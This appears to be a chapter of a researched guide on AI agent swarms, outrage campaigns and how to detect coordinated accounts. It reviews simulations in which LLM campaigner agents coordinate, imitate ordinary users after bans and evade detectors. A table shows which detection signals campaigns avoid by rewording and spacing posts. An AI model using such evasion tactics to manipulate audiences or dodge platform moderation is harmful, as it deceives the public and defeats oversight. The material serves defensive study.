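Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that agents could overcome some of these limits by working together. Their article, published in *Science*, defines a malicious swarm by five properties:

1. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work toward shared goals while varying their tone and content.
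3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people say back.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of scripted accounts were large but slow to change course. A swarm of AI agents would be both large and able to improvise.

Schroeder and colleagues think swarms of AI agents would make false consensus much more convincing. A swarm could introduce the same accusation into several unconnected communities, in the slang of each, and have its agents like one another's posts. People in each community would see what looked like agreement among their peers, which often influences people more than evidence does. The researchers also point out that a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently. Someone who reads posts by 200 agents condemning a company may mistake one operator's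 message for the views of 200 people and repeat it in good faith.

It is unclear how much this would change people's minds. The students who read that most earlier participants had condemned an act became only slightly angrier about it. A swarm could maintain the impression of agreement for months and in many places, which might affect people more than a single note, but nobody has measured that in people.

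The argument about harassment rests on fewer assumptions than the one about false consensus. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of personas sending tailored abuse to a journalist, whistleblower or academic and adjusting it to the victim's replies. To outsiders the abuse would look spontaneous, and the victim might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out that it was automated. A false consensus has little effect unless many people see it, but harassment can succeed even if only the victim sees it, because people tend to read messages addressed to them. An organiser who could not win public attention could also do harm by sending an employer 300 differently worded complaints about a member of staff.

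Much of the article is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", depending partly on how platforms rank posts and make money. They cite evidence that language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and that people have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. But they are projecting when they say that one adversary could run thousands of personas, and that swarms could test millions of variations of a message and spread the best ones. They cite no actual case in the passage on harassment. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

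One of its warnings is that as people learn that agents can imitate a crowd, real complainants become easier to dismiss as bots. A company facing justified anger could benefit from that suspicion even if no one has deployed a swarm.

### What simulated campaigners did

Releasing a swarm on the public to measure its effects would be hard to justify, so researchers have built small social networks of language models. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents on an imitation of X for 50 rounds. Ten were campaigners, instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, had profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election.

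The researchers gave the campaigners three levels of shared knowledge and ran each level three times. At the lowest level, campaigners knew only their goal. At the middle level, they also knew who their teammates were. At the highest, they met every five rounds to review their results and suggest tactics, and a separate agent combined the suggestions into a ranked plan.

| Average over three runs | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
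|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Re-shares by outsiders, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by outsiders, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the outside audience (higher is broader) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Once the campaigner agents knew who their teammates were, they re-shared one another's posts almost exclusively, and holding meetings did not increase this. In the logs, one agent explained that it was re-sharing a post because several teammates had already done so. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without a leader or any private discussion. If so, there may be no chain of command for investigators to find.

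The paper is inconsistent, however, about whether the agents were told how to coordinate. The main text says they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but an appendix says the prompt that named their teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the rise from 0.82 to 0.96 may therefore come from following instructions. Even agents who knew only the goal gave 82% of their re-shares to one another, probably because the secret hashtag showed them who was on their side.

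In this simulation, outsiders re-shared campaign posts more often as coordination increased, but they did not comment more, and the audience did not become more diverse. Comments matter more than re-shares for an outrage campaign.

The campaigners' posts were also very similar in meaning. Their average similarity was about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm to vary its posts, but these campaigners, which shared one model and nearly the same instructions, did not do so without being asked. A careful operator would presumably ask for variety.

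A larger simulation also suggests that a swarm can be effective without a leader. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) placed 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones to spread false news or promote dishonest sellers, and repeated each experiment ten times. Malicious groups whose members watched and imitated one another got more likes, re-shares and comments from ordinary agents than groups whose leader assigned the tasks. According to the researchers, the leader made its followers behave alike, while agents acting on their own initiative tried more approaches.

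The malicious agents also changed tactics when the simulated platform acted against them. Warnings on their posts slowed the spread of false news considerably, so the agents wrote many new posts in more cautious language. When the platform banned some of them, the rest began to imitate ordinary users, and the detection software gradually caught a smaller share.

### Whether more accounts persuade more people

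Ren and colleagues varied the number of malicious agents from one to 100 while keeping the number of initial posts the same. Many accounts that each did little got more engagement than one very active account, although each additional account helped less than the one before. This seems to support the idea that an accusation is more persuasive when it comes from many sources, but the extra accounts may simply have put the posts in front of more agents.

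He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied opinions instead of likes in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. They gave 200 agents the views of real Reddit users on one of four topics, then added 80 campaigners who argued against the majority for 50 rounds. On capitalism, 35.2% of the 200 agents ended up opposed, compared with 2.0% without the campaigners. On abortion, which most agents had favoured, opposition was 20.0% instead of 7.5%. On feminism, it was 0.5% instead of zero.

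He and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the consensus, and describe the consensus on capitalism as weak. That fits poorly with their own figures, in which 89.4% of agents ended up in favour of capitalism without campaigners, the largest majority on any of the four topics. So the simulation shows that results can vary enormously between topics, but it doesn't explain why.

The researchers then used the abortion topic to test what made a campaign effective. Among 200 agents, five or 20 campaigners had no detectable effect, but 40 did. Eighty campaigners who posted only every eighth round had almost no effect. When the campaigners left after ten rounds, opposition finished about 1 percentage point higher than without them. When they stayed for 30 rounds, it finished 5.5 points higher, even though they were absent for the last 20 rounds.

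Compassionate arguments changed more minds overall than moral condemnation did, but condemnation disproportionately affected agents with strong views. That effect may be enough for an outrage campaign, which depends more on getting committed people to act than on persuading undecided people.

One account with a large audience can substantially shift opinion in this kind of simulated population, which is the most useful result for judging how much the number of accounts matters. With a single campaigner among 50 agents, 10.4% of the agents ended up opposed when no one could see its posts, 23.4% when half could, and 42.9% when all could.

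Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, separated the number of accounts from how often agents saw those accounts' posts. They fixed their main design and analysis before looking at the results, which prevents researchers from picking a favorable comparison afterward. In each of 448 trials, 12 ordinary agents spent six rounds discussing a platform policy question, such as whether to label AI-generated content.

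Half of the trials included a campaign. After the opening round, each ordinary agent saw five posts at a time, one from the campaign and four from other ordinary agents. In some of these trials one account wrote all the campaign's posts, while in others four accounts took turns posting their own versions of the same argument. Either way, the 12 agents saw campaign posts 60 times in total. The 112 matched pairs of trials differed only in the source of the campaign's posts.

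The agents reported their positions on a scale from −3 to +3. In the main group of four small models, four accounts moved the agents 0.057 points further in the campaign's direction than one account did, with a likely range of −0.009 to 0.125. In three somewhat larger models, four accounts moved them 0.040 points less than one did, with a likely range from 0.113 less to 0.035 more. Both ranges include zero, so neither difference is reliable. Even the highest value, 0.125 points, is only about 2% of the scale, so four accounts are unlikely to have a large advantage over one for these models under these conditions.

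This is good evidence against assuming that an argument becomes more persuasive just because several accounts make it. It is weaker evidence about false consensus, because each agent saw one campaign post among four others and never saw a crowd that seemed to agree. Four accounts are also a very small swarm. Usman and Williamson do not conclude that coordination is harmless, since real campaigns can use extra accounts to reach more people, target particular groups or exploit people's loyalties.

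The other simulations produced results compatible with this one's. Using more accounts probably helps a campaign mainly by getting its posts seen. If so, someone assessing a wave of hostile posts will learn more from how many people saw them than from how many accounts sent them.

### What a simulated audience cannot show

A real swarm would consist of language models, so a simulation in which models plan, imitate one another and evade bans is fairly direct evidence of what a swarm could do. It is weaker evidence of how an audience would respond, because a real audience would consist of people, who can scroll past an accusation, ask a friend about it, or remember that the target once treated them well. Usman and Williamson acknowledge that their agents have no emotions, long relationships or information from outside the platform, and that nobody has calibrated their results against human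 behaviour. They also found that models differ greatly in how readily they follow a majority, so the choice of model could determine how gullible the simulated audience appears.

Some of the simulated audiences seem very compliant. In Orlando and colleagues' study, more than 80% of the sympathetic agents had adopted the campaign's hashtag after seeing ten of its posts. Whether agents acted also depended partly on a random draw, so the number of re-shares per post can't be used to predict re-sharing on X.

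These simulations also made it easy for campaigners to get attention, which is what a real organiser finds hardest to get. Campaigners made up a fifth of all accounts in Orlando and colleagues' network and more than a quarter in He and colleagues' main experiment. In Orlando and colleagues' network, half of every agent's recommendations also came at random from accounts it did not follow. Five hundred new accounts on a platform with hundreds of millions of users would start with far less attention.

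The four studies measured support for a candidate, the spread of false news, sales by dishonest traders, and opinions about political and policy questions. None simulated a pile-on against a person, and no one in them could be frightened into silence or lose a job, so they can't test the claim that swarms would be effective at harassment.

The models were also weaker than those an organiser could use now. Orlando and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, and Ren and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, both open models from 2024. The models in the equal-exposure test had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, although it uses only 8 to 16 billion at a time (DeepSeek, 2026), and it would write the 50,000 replies for about $17. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a more expensive model, has run engineering projects for days and coordinated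 hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Engineering differs from harassment, but that record makes it harder to dismiss the forecast that one operator could manage thousands of personas.

Stronger models would probably run campaigns better, writing more varied posts and changing tactics faster. Their behavior as an audience is much harder to predict. In the equal-exposure test, four accounts reliably influenced one of the larger models less than a single account did, while most of the smaller models showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

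## Deciding whether accounts are coordinated

The target of several thousand hostile posts can usually see only what each account posted and when. Reading the accounts one at a time rarely settles whether they are acting together, because each may look ordinary. One account's username change probably has an innocent reason, but a group of accounts that keep swapping the same usernames probably doesn't. Most detection methods therefore compare accounts and look for groups too alike to be independent.

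### The standard procedure

Many researchers follow a procedure that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*:

1. Choose a trace, meaning something that accounts could have in common, such as the posts they re-share, their links, their images or the times when they post.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to judge, and link each remaining account to the traces it left.
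3. Give less weight to traces that many accounts left.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
6. Group the accounts that are still connected, and inspect each group by hand.

The usual weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which comes from text search. If the trace is re-shared posts, an account's weight for a post is the number of times it shared the post multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the collection and n is the number that shared the post. A post that few accounts shared gets a high weight, and a post that every account shared is multiplied by log(1), or zero.

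Each account now has a list of weights, one per post. To compare two accounts, cosine similarity multiplies their weights for each post, adds the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score runs from 0, for accounts with no posts in common, to 1, for accounts that shared the same posts in the same proportions.

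Suppose accounts A and B both share posts 1, 2 and 3, while C shares posts 3 and 4.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Account B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Account C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| log(N/n) | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 | 1.099 |

Without weighting, A and B score 1. A and C have only post 3 in common, so they score 1/(√3 × √2), or 0.41, which might look like a moderate connection. Weighting reduces post 3's weight to zero because all three accounts shared it, so A and C score 0. A and B still score 1 because they both shared posts 1 and 2.

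In a pile-on, everyone in the crowd has shared the accusation, so sharing it doesn't distinguish organised accounts from the rest. An investigator has to look at what else the accounts have in common.

### Choices that change the answer

Choosing which trace to compare across accounts means guessing how the organisers work, and a wrong guess may turn up nothing. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to 4.5 million tweets, using five traces. They found 11 coordinated groups, all through retweeted accounts or shared wording. Hashtags, URLs and images produced no connections strong enough to keep, so an investigator who had checked only those would have missed every group. A poorly chosen trace can also pick up unrelated activity. When Pacheco and colleagues used posting times to look for cryptocurrency scams, they also found clusters of ordinary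 spam and advertising.

Accounts should have a minimum amount of activity before they are compared. If A and B had each shared only post 1, they would still score 1 because of a single coincidence. Pacheco and colleagues therefore required at least ten retweets per account when comparing retweets and eight tweets when comparing timing. Too low a minimum produces many perfect scores between accounts that hardly post, while too high a minimum excludes accounts set up for one attack. The people who attacked the Pittsburgh clinic left about a dozen comments each, which would be enough to meet either minimum, but an organiser who used each account only once or twice would escape detection.

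**The time window.** Pacheco and colleagues counted accounts as synchronised if they repeatedly posted in the same half-hour. In their tests, a shorter window gave far fewer matches, and a window of a day gave many false ones. Too long a window links more accounts whenever news breaks, while too short a window misses accounts whose operator has spread out their posts. Even very fast sharing can be normal. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) found that about one in ten forwards on the Telegram channels it studied came within roughly two minutes of the original post.

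Researchers often set the threshold by keeping a fixed share of the strongest links, such as the top 0.5%. This always leaves some links, even if nobody is coordinating, so a cluster alone is not evidence of coordination. Elmas and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, keeping only the top one in 100,000. A loose threshold tends to produce one huge cluster of people who care about the same subject, while a strict one may leave only a few isolated pairs. Trying several thresholds helps, because a group that appears at only one is probably weak evidence of coordination.

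The weights depend on whose posts the investigator collects. If the collection included only A and B, every post they shared would get a weight of log(2/2), or zero, and would no longer count as evidence of coordination. The collection needs a comparison group of people who are angry about the same thing but not under suspicion. Random users are a poor substitute, because almost any angry crowd will look coordinated when compared with people discussing unrelated topics.

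Wang and colleagues reported that 13 states had worked together in their influence operations on Twitter, but the lack of a comparison group may have misled them. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) checked the claim against ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Some pairs of states looked suspicious at first. For example, accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed connected to accounts run from Qatar. But none of the 197 tests found significantly more contact or similarity between states' accounts than between ordinary users. For retweets between the Egyptian and Emirati accounts and the Qatari ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about half the time. The Qatari operation had only 29 accounts, too few to rule out a weak connection, but the original claim needed positive evidence and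 this comparison found none.

### Detecting attacks in someone's replies

Outrage campaigns often reach their targets as replies. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) built one detector for posts under attack and another for the accounts responsible. They worked from 43 collections of accounts that Twitter had removed as state-backed operations, so they had a good record of which repliers belonged to a campaign. They treated a tweet as targeted if it received at least five direct replies from these accounts. Most targets were journalists, news outlets, officials and politicians. A typical targeted tweet received eight coordinated replies, but 54 tweets received more than 1,000.

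The researchers trained the detector on 3,866 targeted tweets and the same number of later tweets by the same people. Using the same people for both groups was sensible because famous people's tweets get more replies than strangers' do. The detector used 99 measurements, including how many likes the replies got, how quickly they arrived and how similar they were. It achieved an AUC of 0.88, which means it scores a targeted tweet higher than an ordinary one 88% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

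The detector for attacking accounts had an AUC of 0.97. Its most useful signal was how closely an account's replies resembled other people's replies to the same tweet. Campaign accounts were also newer. Their median age was about four months, compared with two years for other repliers.

Even with an AUC of 0.97, the detector could falsely accuse many genuine accounts. In a test on equal numbers of campaign and genuine accounts, it caught 92% of the campaign accounts, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were campaign accounts, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. But the full data had only 7,670 campaign accounts and 874,248 others. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 7,000 campaign accounts and 60,000 genuine ones, so about nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine.

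Pote and colleagues also tested a version on data that kept the real proportions. It caught 72% of campaign accounts, and 70% of the accounts it flagged did belong to campaigns. That is much better, but across the full data it would still flag about 2,400 genuine people along with 5,500 campaign accounts. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) argues that coordinated accounts have been a tiny minority in most known operations, and that most earlier research assumed they were a much larger share. A buyer of detection software should therefore ask what proportion of the test accounts were coordinated.

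A detector may also do worse on a new campaign. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of coordinated accounts a detector catches and the share of accounts it flags that are in fact coordinated. A perfect score is 1. A detector trained on a Serbian campaign scored 0.89 on that campaign but between 0.48 and 0.76 on others. Detectors trained on most other campaigns did better on campaigns they weren't trained on. All the campaigns dated from 2021 or earlier, so none of these results shows how well the method would find a swarm.

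### Tracing a raid to its source

Sometimes the attackers are real members of a community, and the target wants to know which community. Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues (2023) built *TUBERAIDER* to identify which community raided a YouTube video. They studied three sources of raids: 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 16 Reddit forums related to incels, people who say they want a partner but cannot find one.

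The software first looks for days when a video gets at least 90 comments and well above its daily average. It then checks whether those comments use the vocabulary of one of the communities. TF-IDF picks out the 20 most distinctive words for each community, just as it picks out posts that only a few accounts share. This method works without information about the subject of the quarrel, because a community's slang changes more slowly than its targets.

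In a test on 200 videos, 50 from each of the three sources and 50 unrelated ones, it was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a more detailed breakdown of 40 videos, it missed four of the ten from 4chan and one of the ten from each of the other two sources. It also wrongly attributed one of the ten unrelated videos to 4chan.

The 75.3% figure doesn't quite measure how well the software detects raids, because the researchers knew which community had linked to each video but not whether its members had attacked it. People on these forums also link to videos they like. For example, someone on 4chan linked to "Let's Groove" by Earth, Wind & Fire. The software correctly labelled the video as unrelated to any community, but the test would have counted this as a mistake.

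A larger trial used 9,999 videos that the communities had linked to. Of these, 1,355 had a large enough surge of comments, and the software traced 700 of them to the right community. Comments on those 700 were only slightly more toxic on average than comments on the rest (0.246 compared with 0.218, on a scale from 0 to 1). Surges were also common. In an earlier sample, videos with any surges had an average of 17.5, before the researchers set a minimum number of comments. A surge is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone organised a raid.

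A vocabulary match can also point to the wrong community. 4chan users had shared a video about Trump's economic record, but the comments on it used language similar to the Trump forum's. They probably would have no matter who shared it. A post directing people to the target, like those in the Pittsburgh clinic's screenshots, is better evidence than any statistical match.

### What language models can hide

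*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, one of the first known botnets to use a language model. Its 1,140 Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to promote suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites and to post harmful comments. Some accounts revealed that they were using a language model by posting messages that began with phrases such as "as an AI language model". The researchers found 1,205 of these tweets. About 81% came from instructions to write harmful or negative content that broke OpenAI's rules, and 12% from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Harmless instructions rarely produced such messages, so the 81% figure doesn't mean that most of the botnet's instructions were malicious.

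An operator could now easily filter out these messages. But the bots' coordination also gave them away, while software for detecting AI-written text could not distinguish them from people, according to a summary of the research by the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne et al., 2026) later reported that comparing either retweets or posting times gave an F1 score of 0.99 on the fox8 accounts, while comparing hashtags caught only 21% of them. The 0.99 may overstate how well these comparisons work, because the genuine accounts came from four older collections, and people who were not discussing the same events as the botnet would be easy to tell apart from it.

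Operators have had three years to learn from fox8. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite BotSim, a simulated botnet run by language models. Detectors trained on older bots were less accurate on it. Their own study tested the detection of coordinated channels instead. They collected messages about the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran from 195 public Telegram channels, then added fictional campaigns written by a language model, each with five to 20 channels. Each campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and most published four campaign posts. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

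| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign leaves this signal | AUC when the campaign avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords the post) |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Shared words | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, but with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims without such names) |
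| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

Comparing links worked perfectly when the posts carried the same link but was useless otherwise. An operator with a language model can easily reword posts, spread them out and drop the links, so passing any of these older tests is little evidence that accounts are not coordinated.

Comparing the meaning of posts held up much better. Software turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. This method found every campaign that posted four times a day. When a campaign made one vague post a day, the method still ranked its channels above most genuine ones, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, at most one from the campaign. An outrage campaign usually needs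 many posts within a few days, so it is less able to avoid detection by posting rarely. But genuine complaints about one incident also have similar meanings, so this method may have more trouble with a pile-on than with general news.

The researchers also tested the detectors on campaigns in *TeleTwin*, their simulation of the Telegram channels, and every detector failed. The simulated genuine channels, all written by one model, were about 40 times as similar to one another in meaning as the real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that posts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people use language models to write them.

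#### Signals that may last

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* suggests that coordination was so visible in the past because people hired to run fake accounts don't care about the cause, so they put little effort into making each account distinctive. AI agents remove that weakness, since a model can maintain 500 different personas as easily as five. But the paper also points out that any campaign has to coordinate its message, and this applies to agents too.

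How accounts treat one another may also reveal coordination. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, campaigners mostly re-shared one another's posts, even without being told who their teammates were. An operator could forbid this, but would lose some of the early likes and shares that make an accusation look popular. Accounts that attack several unrelated targets together are even more suspicious, because people with a shared grievance have little reason to do that. The operator can avoid this pattern by using new accounts for each campaign, but these cost money and start without followers.

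Ariyarathne and colleagues studied how each account's habits change over time. They turned its history into a string of symbols for posts, replies, re-shares and pauses, split it into sessions wherever the account had been inactive, and measured how much each session differed from the one before. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. Across 32 state-backed operations, this method had an average F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for methods based on posting times, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for retweets.

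However, in each test the method learned from labelled accounts in the same campaign it was trying to detect, and the tests used equal numbers of campaign and genuine accounts. It is therefore better suited to finding the other members of a campaign once an investigator has identified some of them than to finding a new campaign. It also needs accounts with a history, which accounts set up for a single pile-on may not have.

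Text detectors may be more useful on groups of posts than on single ones. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) scored individual messages for signs of AI writing, then looked for concentrations of them by time, user and topic. The method recovered clear patterns from artificial campaigns that he had planted in real data. It also found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election, but he had no known campaigns to check those results against. A concentration of AI-written posts could come from one operator, or from many people who asked a chatbot to help them complain about the same thing.

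### Genuine crowds that look coordinated

People who react to the same news often link to the same article and use the same words without being organised. Pacheco and colleagues note that a share button on a news website can also put identical text into many people's posts. The best check is to compare the suspected accounts with other accounts reacting to the same event. If the other accounts are just as similar to one another, the event probably explains the similarity.

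Fans of a singer are harder to clear of suspected coordination, because they may have re-shared the same singer's posts for years before a dispute begins. An investigator who relies on shared history will confidently flag them as coordinated. It may help to ignore everything the accounts have posted about the singer and check whether they still resemble one another.

Activists often coordinate openly. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day in October 2018 was 404 accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags. They were using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president to call for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. The detector correctly flagged the accounts as coordinated, but a platform that treated coordination as proof of fakery might have removed hundreds of people for using a campaign tool.

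Elmas and colleagues found the same problem during the Israel–Hamas war. Their 11 groups contained 541 accounts, and most of the groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One had copied a call for a ceasefire from a Quaker lobbying organisation, and another had copied a request for satellite internet in Gaza during a communications blackout. The researchers suspected that the accounts copying the Quaker message were bots, because they retweeted heavily and had almost no other original posts, but could not confirm this. A real organisation's open campaign can attract fake supporters without the organisation or its other supporters being fake.

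The researchers also checked the 191 posts that the groups had amplified most. They judged 12 misleading, and three groups accounted for all 12. The group with the most toxic language had amplified none of the misleading posts, while a group that promoted a fact-checking organisation had amplified five in a calm tone. So a moderator cannot tell from coordination or anger alone whether an accusation is false.

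Detectors can also wrongly flag some communities more often than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged about 17% of genuine channels. The rate was 27% for channels aligned with Iran, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli channels. The shared-words detector had a different bias, and during the June 2025 war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But both detectors tended to flag channels that relied on the same sources, and members of a close-knit community with a real grievance often rely on the same sources too.

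A detector may flag genuine accounts whose owners were persuaded by a campaign. In the *TeleTwin* simulation, some genuine channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of those channels. Something similar could happen to sincere people who join an outrage campaign that an operator has seeded, so a list of suspicious accounts may include theirs as well as the operator's.

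### What to check before acting against accounts

The first check is to read the posts and search for their wording. If an organisation has published a template or a call to action, the accounts are probably coordinated in the open. They may still be breaking rules on harassment, but calling them fake would require further evidence. Pacheco and colleagues also recommend inspecting suspicious groups by hand, because their method can't show whether a group is malicious or automated. In two of the three cases where they could check, most of the coordinated accounts behaved like humans, so a low score from a bot detector doesn't rule out coordination.

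Next, the investigator should repeat the analysis with a different threshold, time window and trace. If the same group appears when accounts are compared by timing and again by re-shares, for example, chance is a less likely explanation. Failing to find a second signal is weaker evidence that the accounts are not coordinated, because Elmas and colleagues found no pair of accounts that coordinated through more than one trace, and campaigns may divide their tactics among accounts to avoid detection.

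The investigator can also estimate the detector's false positive rate by running it on a crowd known to be genuine, such as people who complained about a similar incident last year. The estimate is rough, but it applies to the kind of people involved, which the developer's published accuracy usually doesn't. The investigator should check the rate separately for each community in the dispute, and will also need it to correct any estimate of how many accounts are bots.

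Public posts alone can rarely prove that one person controls several accounts. Platforms can check their login records, and a model's provider may be able to find the instructions that produced the posts. A target or outside researcher without these records can give the platform a list of accounts and the evidence for each, but should publicly describe the accounts as "apparently coordinated" at most. If a company calls its critics bots and some are real customers, those customers will have another reason to be angry with it.

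Platforms also need stronger evidence for some actions than for others. A platform can delete a death threat without knowing whether anyone organised it. Fairly weak evidence is enough to ask suspicious accounts to confirm a phone number, because most genuine users can do so and carry on. Suspending hundreds of accounts for being fake requires evidence about who controls them. A person should also review each account, because even a network that someone does run may include sincere people who only repeated what they read.

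## Estimating how much of a wave is automated and how far it reached

People who say that bots drove a wave of anger may be talking about its automated share, the percentage of posts that came from automated accounts, or about the bots' reach, the number of real people who saw their posts. A thousand bots without followers can write most of the posts on a subject and reach nobody, while one activist with a large following can reach millions. Reporters often present a figure for one of these measures as if it were the other.

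### The Cracker Barrel logo

On 19 August 2025, Cracker Barrel, an American country-themed restaurant chain, introduced a plainer logo without its picture of an old man leaning on a barrel. Many people on X attacked the change as "woke", and some called for a boycott. Fortune (2025) reported that the critics included Donald Trump Jr. and a rival chain, Steak n' Shake. Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) reports that the company conceded on 25 August that it "could have done a better job" and dropped the logo a day later.

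PeakMetrics, a company that sells social media monitoring to brands, then estimated how many of the posts came from bots.

| Posts on X | Number of posts | Flagged as probably automated |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the first 24 hours | 52,000 | 44.5% |
| Boycott calls in the first 24 hours | about 1,000 | 49% |
| All posts from 19 August to 5 September | about 2.02 million | 24% |

The first two figures attracted the most attention, but the flagged share over the whole period was only a little more than half the first day's share.

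PeakMetrics also concluded that people started the backlash. Activist and meme accounts run by humans, some with large followings, were among the first to call the logo "woke", and bots then repeated the complaint. Gizmodo reported these findings under a much stronger headline than they support, *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*. According to the article, about three quarters of the posts came from people.

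The figure for boycott calls covers fewer than 500 flagged posts. Some accounts posted the same boycott message 10 to 20 times each, so 25 to 50 such accounts could have written all of them. A share of posts can therefore be much larger than the share of accounts behind them, and anyone quoting a share should check whether it counts posts or accounts.

PeakMetrics treats repeated wording as a sign of automation, and found identical phrasing in 70% of the boycott posts. If that refers to the same 1,000 posts, about 700 repeated a phrase, but the company's own detector flagged only about 490. At least 200 posts with copied wording would then have passed as human, which is unsurprising because people also copy slogans.

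The company calls the bots "AI-driven", but its figures don't show that language models wrote the posts. Identical phrasing fits a scripted bot, or a person copying and pasting, better than it fits AI agents, which can easily reword every post. The Cracker Barrel case is therefore evidence about automated accounts in general, but only weak evidence about AI agents.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

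The share of posts that a detector flags is not the share that bots wrote, because every detector misses some bots and flags some people. Correcting for this takes two numbers: the detection rate, which is the share of automated posts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate. The flagged posts are a mixture of bots it caught and people it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = (true share × detection rate) + ((1 − true share) × false positive rate)

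Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

PeakMetrics' account of the findings doesn't give its detector's error rates, so the rates here are illustrative. Suppose the detector catches 80% of automated posts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. The true automated share for the first day would then be (0.445 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or about 41%. If it wrongly flags 30% of human posts instead, the true share would be (0.445 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 29%.

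| Assumed false positive rate (detection rate 80%) | First day (44.5% flagged) | Boycott calls (49% flagged) | Whole period (24% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 61% | 30% |
| 10% | 49% | 56% | 20% |
| 20% | 41% | 48% | 7% |
| 30% | 29% | 38% | impossible |

The correction can raise or lower the estimate. A detector that never flags a human post but misses a fifth of the automated ones gives too low an estimate, which is why the top row is higher than the published figures.

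The estimate for the whole period is the most sensitive to the detector's false positive rate. Depending on that rate, a flagged share of 24% could mean that bots wrote 30% or 7% of the two million posts, a difference of more than 450,000. When a detector flags a small share of posts, a large proportion of those flags may be mistakes.

The last row also shows that the false positive rate can't have been 30% throughout. At that rate the detector would have flagged 30% of the posts even if people had written them all, but it flagged only 24%. If the rate was constant, it was at most 24%, and the 29% estimate for the first day is too low. That estimate is possible only if the false positive rate was higher on the first day. It may have been, because in the first hours of a quarrel people post quickly, share the same pictures and repeat the same phrases, all of which can look automated.

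A large sample does not fix this. With 52,000 randomly chosen posts, chance would move the flagged share by less than half a percentage point either way, but changing the false positive rate from 10% to 20% moves the first-day estimate by more than eight points.

Comparing two periods is safer than relying on either figure alone. If the detector did better than guessing and its error rates stayed the same, a higher flagged share means a higher true share, even if we don't know those rates. This supports the company's claim that automation was concentrated at the start, though first-day crowds may be harder to judge, which would change the error rates.

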